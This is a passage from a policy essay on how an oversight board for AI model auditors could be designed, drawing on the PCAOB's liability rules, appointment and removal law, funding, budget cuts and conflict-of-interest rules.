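Investors who lose money can also sue auditors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly issued shares can sue an accountant who certified misleading accounts in the offering documents, and they do not have to prove intent to deceive. The accountant has a defence if it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts. Investors who sue for fraud over an ordinary annual audit have to prove that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly.

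People harmed by an AI model might find it harder to sue the evaluator. Many US states limit negligence suits against accountants to clients and a few other people whom the accountant knew would rely on the audit. The victims of a cyberattack would probably never have heard of the report on the model that made it possible.

But if courts did allow such suits, a single one could ruin an evaluator. Suppose a model contributes to an attack that causes $2 billion of damage, and a court holds the evaluator responsible for 1%. The evaluator would owe $20 million, more than 30 times the $600,000 it charged for the audit. Careful evaluators might leave the field or be unable to find insurance. An evaluator with few assets could take the risk and go bankrupt if it lost.

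The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed evaluators would protect negligent evaluators as fully as careful ones. A better rule would cap damages, perhaps at ten times the fee, for evaluators that followed the standards, disclosed what they could not examine and kept a complete file. An evaluator that was reckless or hid evidence would lose the cap. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly protects supervisors at audit firms from liability for a colleague's violation if the firm had sound procedures and they reasonably carried out their part.

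Courts would need evidence to apply the cap. The accounting board's inspection and investigation records are generally off limits in private lawsuits, which encourages auditors to be candid with inspectors. An AI law could protect the AI audit board's records in the same way but let courts use that board's final findings.

Shielding developers from damages when they have a favourable audit would be riskier, because they would have much more to gain from finding a lenient auditor.

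## Who appoints, funds and controls the board

A board that can end an auditor's career needs protection from auditors and from politicians who want it to go easier or harder on particular firms. In 2002 Congress concentrated on protecting the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from auditors, and it gave the SEC so much control over the board that its policies now tend to change with the presidency.

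### A private corporation with public powers

The PCAOB is a private corporation, so its staff are not federal employees. The SEC appoints the board's five full-time members to five-year terms, after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two chairs the board, he or she must have stopped practising at least five years earlier.

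| Choice | Reason for it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | It can match private-sector pay | Laws that restrain federal agencies, such as those on rulemaking and paperwork, do not apply |
| SEC appoints the members | Audit firms had too much influence over earlier overseers | Members depend on the SEC, whose majority changes with the presidency |
| Exactly two accountants | The board has some expertise, but accountants cannot outvote the others | Most members have never done an audit |
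| Listed companies pay | Audit firms cannot cut off the money | Companies cannot refuse to pay, however much the board spends |

Dues from the profession's SEC Practice Section funded the Public Oversight Board, the accountants' previous overseer. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to review whether large firms were obeying the independence rules, and the section refused to cover the cost.

Listed companies now pay the accounting board roughly in proportion to their market value, and small ones are exempt. The board can charge more than 8,400 companies, according to a Cato Institute article by former board member Christina Ho. They owe $280.3 million in 2026, an average of about $33,000 each, though the largest companies pay far more.

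This money does not pass through Congress, but the board cannot spend it freely. According to the SEC's approval order for the 2026 budget, the board sent the SEC an outline in March 2025 and a preliminary budget later. The SEC returned comments in November, the board adopted a final version in December, and the SEC approved it in January 2026. The White House budget office also held back $20.6 million under a federal spending-control law. The delay has little effect on the board's spending, because in 2026 the board could use the $22.8 million held back in 2025.

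### Who can dismiss a board member

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally let the SEC dismiss a board member only for good cause. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm that the board had inspected and criticised, challenged this restriction together with an advocacy group, the Free Enterprise Fund.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that two layers of protection from dismissal violated the separation of powers. The SEC could dismiss board members only for good cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. A president who disagreed with the board could therefore neither dismiss its members nor dismiss the commissioners for keeping them. The Court removed the board members' protection and left the rest of the act in force, including the SEC's power to appoint them.

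Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss board members for any reason. It named five new members in 2017, four in 2021 and four in 2026, each time about a year after a new president took office. Some of the old members' terms had run out, but the SEC dismissed the chairman, William Duhnke, in 2021.

The U.S. Supreme Court went much further in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving the kind of cause the law required. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that he could, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such officials. On the same day it voted 5–4 to uphold protection for Federal Reserve governors, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026).

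The ruling applies directly only to the FTC, but its reasoning probably covers the SEC, which also makes binding rules and takes people to court. If so, a president can dismiss SEC commissioners at will, who can in turn dismiss the accounting board's members at will. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss officials appointed by an agency's leaders, such as the board's members, but a president who controls the SEC would rarely need to.

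A federal AI board that inspected and fined auditors therefore almost certainly could not protect its members from dismissal, though one that only wrote voluntary standards might, because it would exercise no executive power.

*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists other tools Congress could use. It could require Senate approval of appointees, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority. Suppose an AI board had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act. The president's party would need at least one vote from the other party. But if the president dismissed both of the other party's members and left their seats empty, the board could not act, which would benefit auditors that wanted to avoid inspection.

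The law could require staff to carry out inspections on a fixed timetable and publish the reports on a fixed date unless four members voted to stop them. Inspections would then continue even if the board were empty or deadlocked, though new rules could be delayed.

### The attempt to abolish the board

In spring 2025 House Republicans proposed giving the PCAOB's duties, and possibly some of its staff, to the SEC. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator* reports that the draft would also have ended the fees that support the board and sent the money to the Treasury. The House passed the plan in May as part of a large tax and spending bill.

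The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions are mainly about taxes and spending. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that abolishing the board did not qualify, and the Senate removed the provision. The board therefore survived largely because of a procedural rule, without a Senate vote on whether the country still needed it.

The SEC then changed the board without a new law. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC names new PCAOB chairman and board members marking leadership shift*. George Botic, already a member, ran the board until Demetrios Logothetis took office as chairman. The SEC appointed Logothetis on 30 January 2026, and Botic stayed on as an ordinary member with a term ending in October 2028.

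The other new members were Mark Calabria, an official at the White House budget office; Kyle Hauptman, who chaired the federal credit union regulator; and Steven Laughton, who had been Christina Ho's counsel at the board. Logothetis, Calabria and Laughton took office on 10 February (PCAOB 2026), and Hauptman followed in August.

The journalist Soyoung Ho reported in December 2025 that the PCAOB had also cut its budget by 9.4%, from $399.7 million to $362.1 million, and planned to shrink its staff from 864 to 817. The chair's pay fell from $672,676 to about $323,000, and the other members' pay from $546,891 to about $317,000. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) welcomed the cuts and said the board's fee "functions as a tax". He had voted against the board's budget in 2007 because he thought its members earned too much.

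Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from May that the PCAOB was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff and some cuts to enforcement. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Closing the office that represents investors is an odd way to save money, because the board's fees are meant to fund investor protection.

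In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC still has to approve it. The budget is 3% smaller than in 2026 and 12% smaller than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

The board also adopted a strategy for 2026 to 2030 that directs investigators towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An AI board should not copy that priority. If an evaluator falsified a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the AI board would need to act before anyone used the model to make one.

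### Was the board accountable enough?

Christina Ho argues that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has "essentially unlimited funding with no meaningful oversight". Its budgets for 2022 to 2025 raised planned spending by about 40% in total, and in 2025 it had more money than the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the US derivatives market. She has also accused the board of padding its budgets, because since 2018 it has spent an average of over 7% less than planned.

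Some of these figures look worse than they are. Consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth over the same four years, so the increase after inflation was about 18%. The derivatives regulator also leaves much routine supervision of firms to the National Futures Association, an industry-funded body whose costs are not in the regulator's budget.

Ho also cites a 2005 analysis by Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Wallison found that the board spent over $500,000 per employee in 2004, compared with $200,000 at the body that then supervised brokers. The board was still setting itself up that year. Its 2026 budget is about $443,000 per employee, roughly half the 2004 figure after inflation.

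Within a year, the SEC had replaced the board's leadership, reduced its budget and roughly halved its members' pay, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could restrain the board. The SEC had strong control all along, but the commissioners in office from 2022 to 2024 wanted a more active board and approved the money for it. An AI board would face the same swings if one agency controlled both its appointments and its budget.

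Ho's criticism of the chair's power is more convincing. The chair is also the chief executive, sets the agenda and is the only member who can call a meeting. A 2021 review for the SEC found that the role of the other members had been unclear since the board began. In her PCAOB *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, Ho complained that Williams had increased the number of deputy general counsels from one to three.

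She proposes that the full board hire and dismiss a separate chief executive, and that any member be able to call a meeting. An AI board should start this way, since dividing one person's powers is much easier before anyone holds them.

Ho also objects that only two of the five members are accountants, the most the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows. She would let a group of practising accountants without conflicts of interest draft standards for the board to consider. This would bring in expertise, but the accountants would be drafting standards that their own firms would have to follow.

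She would prefer to move the whole board into the SEC within three years, where it would follow the ordinary rules for federal agencies and Congress would approve its funding each year. The SEC has begun to do more itself. Soyoung Ho (2026), in *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, reports that it has created a group in its enforcement division to coordinate cases with the board.

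The staff cuts of 2025 are an argument against a full merger. The SEC lost about 15% of its staff that year, and around 40% in some divisions, including the office of its chief accountant. The accounting board planned to lose about 5% of its staff. Separate funding seems to have protected most of its inspectors' jobs. It did not make the board independent of the SEC, and a 43-day government shutdown delayed the SEC's work on the board's budget.

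The audit profession is among the defenders of a separate board to oversee it. *The Future of Audit Regulation* (Teitelbaum, 2025), written for the Center for Audit Quality, credits inspections with measurable improvements in audits and rejects a return to self-regulation. Audit firms benefit when investors trust their work, so their support is probably sincere, but they may also prefer a small specialist board to an agency that can bring securities fraud cases. Teitelbaum wants a "collaborative" approach, which is reasonable for writing standards but riskier for deciding whether an audit was deficient.

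Kara Stein, a member of the PCAOB until the recent changes, defended its freedom to pay salaries close to those in the private sector. A board for AI auditors would need the same freedom.

### Which agency would supervise an AI board?

The SEC is a natural supervisor for the accounting board because it already enforces the law on company accounts. No federal agency has the same responsibility for AI.

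| Possible supervisor | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Long experience of supervising the accounting board and FINRA | Its job is to protect investors, while a dangerous model could harm people who own no shares |
| Commerce Department | It includes NIST, which works on AI testing, and the FRONTIER Act would put its licensing official there | It also promotes US companies' sales, and one new official could reverse its policy |
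| A new commission | Several members with different expertise would have to agree | It would take time to set up, and Congress could starve it of money |
| A state agency | The president could not dismiss its leaders | A federal law could override it |

A new commission would be the best permanent supervisor, mainly because several people would have to agree before it could dismiss a board member or cut the board's budget. The Commerce Department is a more realistic place to start, especially if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. If the department supervises the board, the law should limit what it can do on its own. For example, the department could be allowed to approve the board's total budget but not to remove the money for a particular inspection.

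States have more freedom than Congress to protect board members from dismissal, because *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials. California, for example, could give the members of a state board fixed terms and bar their dismissal without cause, within the limits of its own constitution. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the state's registry of AI auditors, answers to the governor and has no such protection.

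### Who would pay

Suppose an AI board costs $40 million a year, enough for about 100 people at $400,000 each, including overheads. The table compares charging every company that can be required to fund the accounting board with charging only eight frontier developers. For simplicity, it assumes each company pays an equal share.

| | 8,400 listed companies | Eight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee for each | About $4,760 | $5 million |
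| Share of the budget from each | About 0.01% | 12.5% |
| What the board loses if one stops paying | About four days of one employee's time | 12 or 13 employees |

The developers could afford the fees. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so $15 million in fees over those years would be at most 0.3% of its revenue. The danger is that a developer could threaten to leave the country, sue over the fee or lobby to reduce it just as the board was about to publish a damaging finding. No ordinary listed company has that kind of influence over the accounting board.

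Charging by revenue would be fairer to smaller developers but would make the board more dependent on the largest. A developer with 40% of the group's revenue would pay $16 million. The law could reduce its influence in several ways:

- The tax authorities could collect the fee, so that the board never had to ask a developer for money.
- Congress could fix the budget for five years at a time, with an adjustment for inflation.
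- The board could build up a reserve of one year's spending. Over four years, this would cost each of the eight developers an extra $1.25 million a year.
- Large businesses that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending could share the cost. If 2,000 of them paid $10,000 each, they would cover half the budget, and each developer's share would fall to 6.25%.

Sharing the cost with businesses that use AI makes sense only if the board also oversees audits of their systems, since otherwise they would be paying for a service to someone else. The reserve would also need legal protection because politicians who wanted to weaken the board could take it, much as the 2025 House draft would have sent the accounting board's fees to the Treasury.

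Charging the auditors would be a mistake even if they had no influence over the board. Twenty AI auditors would have to pay $2 million each, more than three times the highest estimate for a limited frontier audit. Most small evaluators would have to close or pass the cost on to developers, who would then fund the board indirectly.

### Keeping developers and auditors from controlling the board

An AI board needs a version of the two-accountant rule that covers developers as well as auditors, because many people move between them. At most two of its five members could have worked for either, and not both for the same company. The other seats could go to people with experience in computer security, public health or accident investigation. Developers' engineers could advise the board but not vote.

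Board members should have to sell any shares in AI companies before they start. If someone holds shares in a private company that they cannot sell, the safest rule is not to appoint them. This is stricter than the rule Brundage and colleagues suggest for members of an audit team, because a board member can influence every audit.

Members should also stay out of decisions about their former employers. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, George Kramer notes that the accounting board's ethics rules do not make clear whether its chairman, who once worked at EY, had to withdraw from any challenge by EY to its inspection findings. An AI board could require members to withdraw from such cases for five years and to publish each withdrawal. This would spare readers the kind of doubt they have about the unusually good inspection results of 2025.

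The prospect of a future job could influence a board member even more than a past one. A member who earns $317,000 may expect to earn several times as much at a developer later, and would have little reason to annoy it. The law could bar members from working for developers or AI auditors for two years after they leave. The board should pay them part of their salary during that time, because otherwise few people in mid-career would accept the post. Inspectors should face the same bar, perhaps for one year, because KPMG obtained the accounting board's inspection plans by hiring one of its officials.

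These rules do nothing to stop a government from using the board against a developer it dislikes. A fixed inspection timetable and a requirement to publish the reasons for any extra inspection would help. Auditors should also be able to appeal to a court, not just to the agency that appoints the board.

### A board that several governments appoint

Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint the board. If the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada each chose one of its five members, a new US president could replace one member instead of four, and a developer would have to win over three governments to control a majority.

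US constitutional law makes it difficult for other governments to choose members of a board with power to punish. Only the president, the courts or the heads of federal departments can appoint officials who wield significant federal power. A US agency could formally appoint people whom other governments had nominated, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president would probably need the power to remove them.

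One possible solution is for the international board to write standards, inspect auditors and publish its findings, while each country's own regulator decides whether to fine or bar an auditor. The American regulator could ignore a finding, but it would have to do so publicly while the other four regulators acted on it. An auditor barred in Europe and Japan would be of little use to a developer that sells there.

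Access would be harder to arrange. The US government might refuse to let foreign inspectors read about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, much as China refused to open its audit firms' files. Inspectors with US security clearance could examine that material and report their conclusion to the full board, but the other governments would have to trust them. Foreign inspectors could still check the rest of the audit, including its independence, its sampling and whether the published report matched the non-secret evidence.

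Governments might also protect leading developers based in their countries, and governments with no such developers might favour costly rules that fall on foreign companies. Majority voting would limit both problems better than giving every government a veto, which would let the most protective government block any finding.

Setting up such a board could take years of negotiation, but the audits in Illinois begin in January 2028. Countries could start by having their inspectors join one another's inspections and by agreeing on what an engagement file must contain. That would need little or no new law. Before giving up control over appointments, governments could see whether inspectors from different countries reach the same conclusions.
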